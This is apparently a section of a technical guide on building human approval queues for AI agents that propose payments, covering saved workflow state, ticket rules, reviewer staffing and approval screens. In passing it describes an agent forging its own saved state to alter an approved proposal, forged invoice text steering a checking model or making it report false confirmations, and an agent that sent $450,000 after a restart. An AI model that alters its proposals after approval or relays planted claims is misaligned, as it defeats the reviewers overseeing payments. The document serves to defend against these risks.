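AWS accepts the token only from callers in the same AWS account, but a program in that account with the right permissions and a copy of the token could return any answer. The token should therefore stay on the approval server and never appear in an email to the reviewer.

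### Comparing the restart points

| | LangGraph | Temporal | OpenAI Agents SDK | AWS Step Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the stop | A node calls `interrupt()` | The code reaches a wait | The model calls a tool that needs approval | The workflow enters a state that waits for a token |
| What the software saves | The graph's shared state | The input and the result of each step | A `RunState`, which the application must store | The workflow's current state and data |
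| What identifies the paused run | Thread ID | Workflow ID | A label the application chooses | Task token |
| What wakes it | A new call with the thread ID and an answer | A Signal or a timer | A new call with the loaded `RunState` | The returned token or a timeout |
| Where execution restarts | First line of the interrupted node | First line of the workflow, with recorded results up to the wait | The pending tool call | The next state |
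| Longest wait | No limit | No limit on time | As long as the application keeps the data | One year |

For payments, the restart point matters most because it determines which code runs a second time. LangGraph is easy to add to an existing agent, but an ordinary-looking line of code above `interrupt()` can change what the reviewer's answer applies to. Temporal requires more discipline from programmers but also recovers from crashes unrelated to a hold. Step Functions is the easiest to reason about, but the firm has to split its workflow into states and keep it on AWS. Any of the four can still repeat a payment if a crash comes at the wrong moment.

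A firm can also combine them. An agent built with OpenAI's library might prepare the proposal and then finish, leaving a separate Temporal workflow to hold it. The firm would then need to store only a short payment proposal overnight instead of a whole conversation with a model.

### Lobstar Wilde: a restart that lost a balance

In February 2026 an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde gave away a large holding of cryptocurrency tokens after a restart. Its developer, pashpashpash, had built it on OpenClaw, software for running personal agents, and had given it a wallet containing $50,000 (*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*). A stranger had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

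The agent made a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The faulty message stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected every further request. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it normally prompts the agent to save important facts, but this conversation crashed first. The developer had to start a new session, where the agent still had its files on disk but not its knowledge of the 52 million tokens, which had existed only in the old conversation.

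At the developer's suggestion, the new session read the old conversations and picked up the agent's habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens for people who begged online. It bought about $300 worth for one of them, then checked the balance and found 52 million tokens. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it, worth roughly $450,000 by the developer's estimate.

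The developer's account is first-hand and technically specific, but nobody seems to have checked it independently. SolanaFloor repeats the same explanation. The agent had no approval queue, and it crashed rather than being suspended deliberately. Still, the case shows how a restarted agent can recover its routine from a log without recovering the facts that made the routine safe. If the software had saved the earlier balance, it could have subtracted it from the new one. Better still, it could have taken the amount to send from the purchase receipt, without using the balance.

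### What the saved state should contain

For the $48,200 payment, the saved state might look like this.

```
format_version:    3
workflow_id:       invoice-20417
ticket_id:         T-8841
held_at:           2026-10-14 16:05 UTC

proposal:
    supplier_id:   S-0733
    account:       full account number
    invoice:       20417
    amount_cents:  4820000
    currency:      USD

evidence:
    invoice_file:  storage reference and fingerprint
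    account_changed_on:  2026-10-12
    register_read_at:    2026-10-14 16:04 UTC

policy:
    version:       2026-09
    rule:          single payment over $10,000
```

The proposal contains the exact values the payment service needs. "Pay invoice 20417" would not be enough, because the software would have to look up the account again after the approval and might find a different one. Storing the amount in cents avoids the rounding errors that some number formats introduce.

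The evidence records the information the software had when it held the payment. The invoice itself can stay in a document store. The *fingerprint*, or hash, is a short value computed from the file. Changing the file will almost certainly change this value, so the software can detect in the morning if someone replaced the invoice overnight. The time when the software last checked the supplier register matters too, because information from the previous afternoon may be out of date by morning.

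The policy version records which rules applied. If the firm raises the agent's limit to $50,000 while the ticket is waiting, an auditor can still see why the software held the payment.

The format version lets newer software read older data. Suppose version 2 stored the amount in dollars and version 3 stores it in cents. A program that confuses the two could pay $482 or $4.82 million instead of $48,200. OpenAI advises developers to store a version marker with any approval that may wait for a while, and its JavaScript guide suggests installing two versions of the library side by side so that each can load its own pending runs. For small changes, Temporal describes a simpler precaution, which is to have the workflow take all its input as one object. Developers can then add an optional field later without breaking workflows that are already running.

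The saved state should not contain credentials, because a bank password or access key would end up in every backup and be readable by anyone who can open the database. OpenAI warns that a serialised run includes the application's own context data, so any key a programmer put there is stored too. Replacing the context when the run loads doesn't remove the key from the stored copy. OpenAI's library does leave out its own tracing keys, which it uses to send diagnostic data to a monitoring service, unless the developer asks for them to be included.

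The saved state cannot include live connections either. It can name the payment service, and the resumed workflow can open a new connection to it. LangChain likewise recommends passing only simple values, such as text, numbers and lists, to `interrupt()` because some checkpointers cannot serialise functions or complex objects.

The software should save the workflow's state before it creates a ticket for the reviewer. If it created the ticket first and crashed before saving, the reviewer could approve a payment that no workflow was waiting to make. If it saves the state first and then crashes, the payment is held without a ticket, and a routine job can find such payments and create the missing tickets.

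### Encryption and retention

The saved state contains bank details and perhaps confidential contracts, so the firm should encrypt it. Encryption by the database protects the data if a disk is stolen, but not from someone who logs in with ordinary read permission. To protect against that, the application must encrypt the data before storing it and keep the key outside the database. Temporal supports this approach. If a developer sets up encryption, the data is encrypted before it is sent to an external store, according to Temporal.

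The encryption key must last as long as the saved data does. AWS lists a disabled or deleted key among the possible errors for the call that resumes a workflow, so an administrator who removes old keys could block a payment that a reviewer has already approved.

The firm also has to decide when to delete saved state. If it deletes too early, the workflow cannot continue. Temporal gives a rule for data in an external store, which should last longer than

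maximum running time of a workflow + retention period for finished workflows.

Temporal doesn't delete external files, and a failed request can leave behind a file that no workflow uses, so the firm needs its own deletion rule. For example, if the firm lets a payment workflow run for at most 10 days and keeps finished ones for 90, it should keep the invoice files for more than 100 days. If a workflow has no maximum running time, there is no safe date to delete its files.

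The firm can copy the proposal, evidence and decision into the ticket's permanent record, in case auditors ask about the payment years later. Once the workflow has finished, the firm can delete the rest of its saved state, including drafts and model conversations.

### Checking stored state before loading it

A workflow that resumes from altered data can pay the wrong account even if its code is correct. Someone with write access to the database could replace the supplier's account number while the ticket waits for review. With OpenAI's library, they might not need a reviewer at all, because the serialised `RunState` also stores approvals, including any that cover all later calls to the same tool. OpenAI's documentation discourages programmers from changing this state directly, but that won't stop someone who is trying to steal money.

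Loading saved state can be dangerous because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can make a program run code hidden in the data. JSON contains only plain values, so it is a safer choice for storing it.

To detect changes, the software can store a *message authentication code* with the state, which is a short value computed from the data and a secret key. An attacker who changes $48,200 to $84,200 can't compute a matching value without the key, so the software will refuse to load the altered state. The key must be kept where neither the database nor the agent can access it. If the agent could write valid saved states, it could alter its own proposal after the hold.

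An attacker could replace the saved state with an older copy from before someone corrected the proposal, and the copy's original code would still be valid. The software should compare the state's ticket ID and revision number with those on the ticket, which the database user that stores workflow states can't change. It should also check the format version and confirm that every field has a sensible value, such as a positive amount and a known currency. If any check fails, the software should keep the payment on hold and alert someone. Automatically building a new proposal from whatever data remains would risk repeating Lobstar Wilde's mistake.

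## The ticket: who decides, in what order and by when

Saving the workflow's state keeps the $48,200 payment from getting lost overnight, but someone still has to decide on it. That person works from the ticket, whose status determines what can happen to the payment next.

### Ticket statuses

| Status | Meaning | Possible next status |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | No reviewer is working on the ticket | Claimed, expired, cancelled |
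| Claimed | One reviewer has taken the ticket, and nobody else can decide it | Approved, edited, rejected, waiting, expired, cancelled |
| Edited | A reviewer has changed the proposal | Waiting, rejected, cancelled |
| Approved | Everyone whose approval the rules require has given it, but the payment has not started | Used, expired, cancelled |
| Used | The payment service has taken up the approval to make the payment | None |
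| Rejected | A reviewer or a rule has refused the payment | None |
| Expired | The time limit passed before the payment started | None |
| Cancelled | Someone withdrew the proposal, perhaps because a colleague had paid the invoice by hand | None |

Claiming a ticket stops two reviewers from phoning the same supplier. The claim should lapse after perhaps 30 minutes, so that the ticket doesn't stay locked if its reviewer goes home. If a payment needs two approvals, the ticket goes back to waiting after the first.

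The software must make every other change of status impossible. If a ticket could go from waiting to used, the firm could make a payment that nobody had approved, and if it could go from used back to approved, the firm could pay twice. Rejected and expired tickets must stay closed even if the reviewer changes their mind. Someone can open a new ticket, which will go through the risk check with current facts. The new ticket should show any earlier refusal, because an agent that proposes the same invoice again might otherwise get a more lenient reviewer.

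A ticket that a reviewer edits must be checked and approved again. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, requires a new approval whenever the details of a payment change. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for enforcing rules on agents as they run, sends any action that a reviewer modifies back through the rule checks. The firm should do both. Suppose the reviewer corrects the amount to the $42,800 shown on the invoice. The software runs the rules again, raises the ticket's revision number and returns the ticket to waiting. A colleague then has to approve it, because the reviewer who typed the new amount has prepared part of the payment.

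The database can enforce these rules by attaching conditions to the change itself.

```
change ticket T-8841 to "approved"
only if  status is "claimed"
    and  claimed_by is this reviewer
    and  revision is the one this reviewer saw
    and  the deadline has not passed
    and  this reviewer is not one of the makers
```

The database checks the conditions and changes the status in one indivisible step. If a colleague cancels the ticket just before the reviewer clicks "approve", the click changes nothing and the reviewer gets an error message. Hiding the "approve" button from people who aren't allowed to use it helps but is not enough, since they could send the request without the button. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for controlling which documents agents may read, similarly bars people from publishing their own drafts. It enforces this rule on the server, so a faulty or altered screen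 cannot get around it.

### Who counts as the maker

Maker-checker requires the approver to be someone other than the maker, but several people may have influenced a payment that an agent proposes. In the example, an employee told the agent to clear the week's invoices, and the agent wrote the proposal. A technical team had chosen the model and written its instructions, and someone had entered the supplier's new bank details two days earlier.

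If the ticket names only the agent as the maker, any human can be the checker, including the employee who instructed the agent. That employee could submit a false invoice, tell the agent to pay it, and then approve the payment themselves, which is the one-person theft that maker-checker should prevent. Even an honest employee is a poor checker of an invoice they gave the agent, because they already believe it is genuine.

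Ordinary access-control software tends to cause this problem. An instruction may pass from a person to a planning agent, then to a second agent that carries out the plan. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), existing systems typically keep only the most recent caller in such a chain. Tallam proposes keeping the whole chain and allowing each link only part of the previous link's authority. An approval queue can use the same record to list every maker, and can add the employee who changed the bank details to that list.

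It is less clear whether the technical team should approve payments. Its members did not prepare this payment, but anyone who can edit the agent's instructions could make it propose one. The simplest rule is that nobody may have permission both to change the agent and to approve its payments. At a firm with three people in finance, this may leave no eligible checker on some days, and the owner or an outside accountant may have to approve payments instead.

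### A second AI model as the checker

A second model could check the payment in seconds at any hour. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud guidance recommends this kind of arrangement and mentions financial firms where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper also relays the objection that agents able to approve one another's requests can in effect approve their own. For example, if the accounts-payable agent can message the checking agent, it can pass on a forged instruction from the invoice.

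Even models that cannot communicate tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a test of whether one sentence follows from another. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one of the 1,000 items would have fooled all nine models. In fact 51 did. Kohli measured the overlap with a standard formula,

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

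where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. By the same formula, two models would be worth about 1.4 independent votes.

Using a model from another company probably won't fix this. Kohli's panel was already mixed, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In that study, ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

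Both papers tested models on judging language, so the figures may not apply to payments. A second model might be quite good at spotting a duplicate invoice. But a falsified supplier register would mislead both the agent and the second model, while a human checker can phone the supplier. The firm should let a second model add a hold but not release one, as with the agent's confidence.

### When a second approver helps

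Adding a second human approver seems an obvious way to make large payments safer. If each reviewer misses 30% of bad payments and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they always miss the same payments, the second reviewer adds nothing and the pair still misses 30%. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *φ* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 0.3 and *φ* at 0.5, the pair misses 19.5%.

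Reviewers can miss the same payment because they look at the same misleading evidence. They may also take less care because they know someone else is reviewing it. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. Other studies measured effort directly in simulated chemical-plant work and found that people checked an automated system less when they had a partner. In one, two people together checked no more of the system's decisions than one person alone.

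In those experiments, the partners worked at the same time. In an approval queue, the second reviewer usually acts after the first and may see the first approval, which could make the problem worse. If having a partner raises each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 55%, the pair misses about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), the same as one reviewer working alone, even if their misses are uncorrelated. In 2020, Citibank mistakenly paid the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, even though three people handled the payment.

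A second approver can still be worth the cost. Using the earlier invented figures, the expected loss on the $48,200 payment is $289 with one reviewer and about $87 with two independent reviewers, so the second review saves $202 and costs $17. For an ordinary payment of the same size, with a 0.2% chance of being wrong, it saves only $20. A second approver also causes more wrong refusals. If each reviewer refuses 2% of good payments and both must approve, nearly 4% of good payments will be refused.

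To benefit from a second reviewer, the firm should hide the first reviewer's decision from them and give the two different jobs. One could phone the supplier while the other compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note. The ticket should record what each of them checked. *Lean back or lean in?*, a paper on people working alongside robots, notes that people are likely to put in less effort when nobody can trace the outcome to a particular team member.

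The two reviewers must also approve the same version of a transaction. *Provable Compliance* (2026), which proposes a protocol for authorising transactions, gives the example of a bank payment file that is released only when two approvals carry the same digest, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. Without this rule, one reviewer could approve a payment to the old account and the other a payment to the new one, and the software would still count two approvals.

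### Routing tickets to reviewers

The software first has to find the people with enough authority. A firm might let an accountant approve up to $25,000, the financial controller up to $100,000 and the finance director anything above that. The $48,200 ticket would go to the controller. The limit should apply to the total of related tickets, because otherwise five held payments of $9,640 to one account could go to five accountants, none of whom would see the whole $48,200.

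An approver's skill can matter as much as their rank. An employee who knows the supplier may recognise a strange invoice sooner than a director would, and a currency trade needs someone who can judge the quoted rate. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives from companies that sell payment software named payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information as reasons to involve a person. These reasons are also a sensible basis for choosing the approver. Unfamiliar activity might go to someone who can call the supplier, and conflicting documents to someone in purchasing.

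After routing, the tickets must be put in order. First come, first served is fair but ignores the *cut-off time*, the latest time the bank will accept a payment for that day. Suppose a reviewer has two tickets at 4:00 p.m. The older one takes six minutes to review and is due tomorrow. The newer one takes 15 minutes and has a cut-off of 4:20 p.m. If the reviewer works in order of arrival, the newer ticket is finished at 4:21, one minute late. If the reviewer takes the earlier cut-off first, both payments go out on time.

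Sorting by deadline lets anyone who can set a deadline jump the queue. Fraudsters like to create urgency, so an invoice marked "pay today or we stop deliveries" should not move up because of those words. The software should take the due date from the firm's contract with the supplier. A reviewer who runs out of time should let the cut-off pass, since a late payment usually leads to a small fee or an awkward phone call, while a bad one may lose the firm $48,200.

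### How many reviewers a queue needs

The firm in the example could probably manage with one or two reviewers. But suppose a large company's payment centre receives 75 tickets an hour, and each takes six minutes to review. That is 450 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy 7.5 reviewers. The centre needs more reviewers than that, because tickets arrive unevenly and a reviewer's idle time at 10:00 can't be used at 11:00.

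Besanson estimates the wait with the M/M/c model, a standard model from queueing theory. The two Ms stand for random arrivals and random review times, and *c* is the number of reviewers. The mean wait before a review starts is

*W* = *P* ÷ (*cμ* − *λ*),

where *λ* is the number of tickets arriving per hour, *μ* is the number one reviewer can finish per hour, and *P* is the chance that a new ticket finds every reviewer busy. In this case, *λ* is 75 and *μ* is 10. *P* comes from a longer formula known as Erlang C.

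| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Chance that a ticket has to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 81% | 9.7 minutes |
| 9 | 83% | 51% | 2.0 minutes |
| 10 | 75% | 31% | 0.7 minutes |

Adding a ninth reviewer cuts the mean wait by almost four-fifths and, at $48 an hour, costs 64 cents a ticket. Adding a tenth costs the same but shortens the wait by little more than a minute.

Some tickets will wait much longer than the average. With eight reviewers, the model predicts that 35% of tickets will wait more than ten minutes and nearly 7% more than half an hour. With nine, it predicts that only about 4% will wait more than ten minutes.

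These figures assume that tickets arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. They also assume that reviewers take tickets from a single queue in order of arrival, work equally fast and never take breaks. An agent that processes invoices in batches violates the first assumption. If all 75 tickets arrived at the start of the hour, they would wait an average of 25 minutes for one of eight reviewers, even if every review took exactly six minutes.

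A small error in the review time matters even more. If the average is seven minutes instead of six, the work would fully occupy 8.75 people. Eight reviewers could not keep up, and with nine, the mean wait would be about 25 minutes. Reviewers may also have other duties. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose members check AI drafts alongside their other tasks, and shows that AI can lengthen the average wait even when it reduces the human time per task.

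If arrivals exceed capacity, the model gives no average wait because the queue keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in high-risk fields, tracks the backlog from one period to the next as

new backlog = max(0, old backlog + new work − capacity).

If 90 tickets arrive each hour and each takes six minutes to review, they bring 540 minutes of work, but eight reviewers can complete only 480. After eight hours, the backlog is 480 minutes, or 80 tickets. A manager who asks for five-minute reviews to keep up has changed the control without telling anyone. *Flow-by-Flow* instead caps the reviewers' hours and lets the surplus tickets wait.

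*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. Above that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also suggests tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each ticket. For example, a sudden rise in approvals per hour may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the tickets.

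### Holding fewer payments when the queue is long

The firm could also send fewer tickets when reviewers are busy. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for social media posts. Platforms commonly use fixed thresholds, sending a post to a human if a model's estimate of its harm falls in a middle range. Because these thresholds don't change with workload, reviewers get more posts than they can handle on busy days, and on quiet days they sit idle while the model makes mistakes they could have prevented. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post for review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the model exceeds the delay its review would add for other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

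For payments, the firm would count the cost of delaying other tickets on top of the $17 cost of a hold. If that delay cost $10 in a busy queue, the break-even amount for ordinary payments would rise from about $12,140 to $19,290.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, which studies questions that a language model can either answer or pass to an expert. The best policy passes on fewer questions as the expert's queue grows. The software has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from questions that go to the expert. In tests on medical exam questions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A policy that treated the confidence scores as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

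Both methods have a serious problem when used for payments. In the model used by Saketos and colleagues, the queue has a maximum length, and once it is full the system must accept the AI's answer, which for a payment would mean sending the money without a review. A fraudster could fill the queue with a hundred unremarkable invoices of $13,000, then submit the one they want paid without review. Both papers also assume that reviewers are always right, so they don't account for mistakes made by tired reviewers. On busy days, a firm could reasonably raise its limit for long-standing suppliers with unchanged accounts, but it should keep holding payments to changed accounts however long the queue gets.

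### What happens when nobody answers

Each ticket needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes.

| On timeout | Effect on the $48,200 payment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The ticket expires and the firm does not pay | The firm may still owe the money |
| Keep holding | The ticket stays in the queue | It may stay there for months |
| Escalate | The ticket goes to another reviewer, usually a more senior one | Senior staff may be just as busy |
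| Pay | The money goes out without a decision | The hold only delayed the payment |

Besanson argues for refusal, since allowing actions when no reviewer is available would remove human oversight just when the load is heaviest. In his example, a purchase order of at least €50,000 waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the software then denies it. That is a very short wait, since about a third of tickets in the payment centre with eight reviewers would still be waiting after ten minutes. Refusing a purchase order does less damage than refusing a supplier's bill, because the firm doesn't yet owe anything.

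For supplier payments, combining escalation with expiry works better. The $48,200 ticket could go to a second controller after four working hours and to the finance director after a day. If nobody has decided after three days, the ticket expires and the software alerts the employee responsible for the supplier. Paying on timeout is hard to defend for any payment that was worth holding. If the firm would rather pay than wait, it can pay at once and flag the transaction for later review.

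If each payment has its own workflow, the agent can prepare the next invoice while the $48,200 payment waits for approval. The software must then set aside the money for the held payment. If the bank account contains $60,000, the agent should treat only $11,800 as available. Steps that depend on the payment, such as telling the supplier that the money is on its way, also have to wait.

An agent that stops at every hold wastes time but never has more than one ticket open, while one that carries on could fill the queue overnight. A cap on open tickets, say 20 per agent, lets an agent work through most holds and limits how much of the queue it can take up. An agent that reaches the cap may need review anyway.

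### What oversight costs

Reviewers may cost more than the AI. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that McKinsey found human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service AI agent. *Tokens*, the units of text that AI companies charge for, made up 20 to 25%.

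The figures come from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for managers, and are less certain than the retelling suggests. McKinsey says token costs "frequently" make up that share for a banking customer service agent, but it names no bank and does not explain how it measured the costs. The percentages exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure. They also concern customer service, where a typical review may be quite different from checking a supplier's bank account. For signing up new bank customers, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs.

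A high percentage for oversight also doesn't show that a firm spends too much on reviewers. If oversight is 72.5% of the variable cost and tokens are 22.5%, halving the price of tokens raises oversight's share to about 82%, even though the firm pays its reviewers the same amount. The cost of reviews per bad payment stopped is a more useful figure. It equals the earlier break-even amounts, about $1,214 for changed accounts and $12,140 for ordinary payments.

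McKinsey recommends redesigning workflows so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. The firm in the example may do best to start with the supplier register. If it confirmed changes of bank details as they arrived, the controller would not have to make a phone call while the $48,200 payment waits.

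## What the reviewer needs to see

The controller who claims the $48,200 ticket knows little about the payment beyond what the screen shows. In two expensive mistakes at Citigroup, neither involving an AI agent, people clicked through several checks without understanding what they were about to send.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the software built a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

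Two British regulators later fined the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what the trader saw.

The trader first looked at a field that normally shows the value of the order. The software calculates this value by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and moved on, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

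A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which cancel an order whatever the trader does, but most were soft blocks, which the trader can override. The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list.

One soft warning concerned the value of the whole basket, which was far above its $100 million limit. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), this warning was at the bottom of the list. It also contained no figure, because the software had no price to calculate one. It read: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" is the total value of the basket.)

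The hard blocks cancelled the largest orders. A final confirmation box then correctly showed that the remaining 291 orders totalled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A trading algorithm began selling the shares in small batches. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, and the firm lost $48 million.

Showing the reviewer the right number is not always enough. The last box displayed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader still missed the mistake. The trader had already checked the value once and dismissed a long pop-up, so perhaps this box looked like a formality. It also had no other figure to compare the total with. The trader discovered the mistake on a different screen, in a risk report that should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion but showed minus $800 million and falling.

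The regulators' figures differ in places because the regulators counted different things. The FCA reports that hard blocks stopped 58 orders, while the PRA counts 65 hard-block alerts. An order that exceeded both the $2 billion value limit and the 200 million share limit could set off two alerts, so the figures would agree if seven orders set off both. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion. The FCA's press summary puts the total blocked by the firm's controls at $255 billion, which includes another $7 billion that the trading system refused because of missing data and closed markets. That left $189 billion for the algorithm to sell.

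A hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and London added one of $4 billion eleven days after the incident. A $3.9 billion basket, 67 times what this trader intended, would still pass that limit, and only a person reading the screen could stop it.

### Citibank and Revlon

On 11 August 2020, Citibank made a mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon and passed the company's payments on to the lenders. That day it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest. To do this in its loan software, Flexcube, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then direct the $894 million of principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank.

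*Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, explains how the money left the bank. Flexcube sends payments out by wire unless someone overrides that default. According to the bank's manual, overriding it required entering the wash account in the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields. The maker filled in only PRINCIPAL. The maker, the checker and the senior manager who gave final approval all believed this was enough.

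The screen seemed to confirm their belief. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes a screenshot in which the user has clearly directed PRINCIPAL to an internal ledger account. The checker emailed the manager that the principal was set to go to the wash account, and the manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

When the checker released the transaction, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds "will be sent out of the bank", and the checker clicked "YES" to continue. The warning did not give the amount or specify whether the funds were the interest, the principal or both. The same warning would have been true of a correct transaction, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

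All three people knew what they wanted to happen but misunderstood what one setting did. A fourth approver with the same misunderstanding would have approved the payment too. A line reading "$901.7 million will leave the bank" would have directly contradicted what they believed.

The checker found the error the next morning while comparing the previous day's debits and credits. Some lenders returned about $385 million when Citibank asked, but managers acting for others refused to return about $500 million. A trial court allowed them to keep it in 2021. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022, more than two years after Citibank sent the wires, and sent the case back. It held that the managers had notice of the mistake and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

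### A screen for the $48,200 payment

In both cases, staff had to work out a transaction's result from settings, codes or a list of fragments. An approval screen should state the result directly. For the running example, the screen might look like this, with an invented supplier name and account numbers.

```
TICKET T-8841                       Held since 14 Oct 2026, 16:05 UTC

THIS PAYMENT
  Total:      $48,200.00, one wire
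  Account:    5520 0187 3946
  Payee:      Harlow Packaging (supplier S-0733)

DIFFERENCES FROM EARLIER PAYMENTS
  Account:    NEW since 12 Oct 2026
              The last 11 payments went to 3308 4471 2065
  Amount:     within the usual range, $31,400 to $52,900

REASON FOR THE HOLD
  Single payment over $10,000

STILL UNKNOWN
  Nobody has phoned the supplier about the new account
  The firm does not know who owns the new account

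DOCUMENTS
  Invoice 20417 | Order | Delivery note | Request to change account

IF THIS PAYMENT IS WRONG
  The firm may not be able to get the money back

[ Refuse and close ticket ]
[ Keep on hold ]
[ Approve: send $48,200.00 to account 5520 0187 3946 ]
```

The software should take the payee, account and amount it displays from the saved proposal. The approval also has to be tied to these values, because otherwise the software could display them correctly and later send something else. The account number appears in full because the bank may pay by number even if the name doesn't match, and because the controller will need to read it to the supplier over the phone.

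The total must cover everything that the approval releases. If the ticket contained five payments of $9,640, the first line should still read $48,200. When the software cannot calculate a total, it should display a message saying that and disable the approve button. Citigroup's software instead showed a believable value in one field when a price was missing, and it let the trader override a pop-up warning that the total was unavailable.

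Comparing the payment with earlier ones gives the reviewer something to react to, as the risk report did for the Citigroup trader. Here the danger is that the money is going somewhere new. A controller who looked only at the amount would feel reassured, because it is ordinary for this supplier.

The reason for the hold can mislead the reviewer in the same way. The payment was held because it is over $10,000, and a reviewer may take this as an instruction to check the amount. The screen should therefore show the changed account prominently, even though the amount triggered the hold. If several rules apply, the screen should list all of them.

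A list of unknowns keeps reviewers from mistaking a blank for good news. For each check, the software should distinguish between "passed", "failed" and "not done". If a box for "supplier confirmed by phone" is empty, it could mean that the supplier didn't answer, that the supplier denied changing its account, or that nobody called. Only a denial is proof of trouble, but none of the three supports paying.

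Knowing whether a payment can be recalled helps the reviewer decide how long to spend on it. The screen should not label a payment reversible merely because the bank accepts recall requests, since Citibank sent recall notices within a day and still had to sue. For a card payment, the screen could show the last date for disputing the charge.

Finally, each button's label should describe what will happen to the money. "Override soft warnings" described what would happen to the warnings, and a trader in a hurry could click it without thinking about $196 billion of orders. "YES" in Flexcube was worse, because it answered a question that left out the amount. The approve button in the example repeats the amount and account, and pressing Enter should not trigger it. The refuse button mentions closing the ticket because the reviewer will not be able to reopen it.

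*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regulated firms, defines several levels of autonomy for agents. At the level where a person approves every material action, the agent's software must show that person the specific resource the action will affect, which for a payment is the account. Under the proposal, a firm's claim to operate at a given level fails if its approval logs show that reviewers accept actions reflexively, so a good screen would not be enough if reviewers stopped paying attention after many approvals.

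### Evidence and the agent's account of it

An agent can also write an explanation for the reviewer. For this payment it might write:

> Invoice 20417 matches the purchase order and delivery note. The supplier recently updated its bank details, and the account matches our register. I recommend approval.

Every factual statement in the explanation could be true and the money could still go to a fraudster, because the register changed two days ago. The explanation also omits the fact most likely to change the decision, which is that nobody has phoned the supplier.

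An invoice could contain false statements. If it includes the line "New account confirmed by telephone on 12 October", the model may report that the supplier has confirmed the account, without mentioning that the claim came from the invoice. The reviewer would then mistake the fraudster's claim for the firm's own finding.

For this reason, the reviewer needs to see more than the agent's summary. A reviewer who sees only the summary can judge whether it is well written and consistent, but not whether the agent misread a document or left something out. The email in the Revlon case had a similar weakness, although a person wrote it. It told the manager what the checker believed the setting would do, and the manager believed the same thing.

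It helps to be strict about what each item on the screen can establish.

| Item | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Account number in the payment | Saved proposal | Where the money will go |
| Date the account changed | Supplier register's change log | When someone changed the register |
| Invoice | An outside sender | That the firm received this document |
| Supplier's confirmation by phone | Call to a number on file before the change | That someone at that number recognises the new account |
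| "I recommend approval" | The agent | What the model wrote |

The software should keep the agent's text in its own labelled box below the evidence. It should display that text without links, colours or symbols, because text in an invoice could make the model produce a convincing green "verified" mark. The screen should also show the phone number already on file, so the controller doesn't take one from the invoice or the agent's text.

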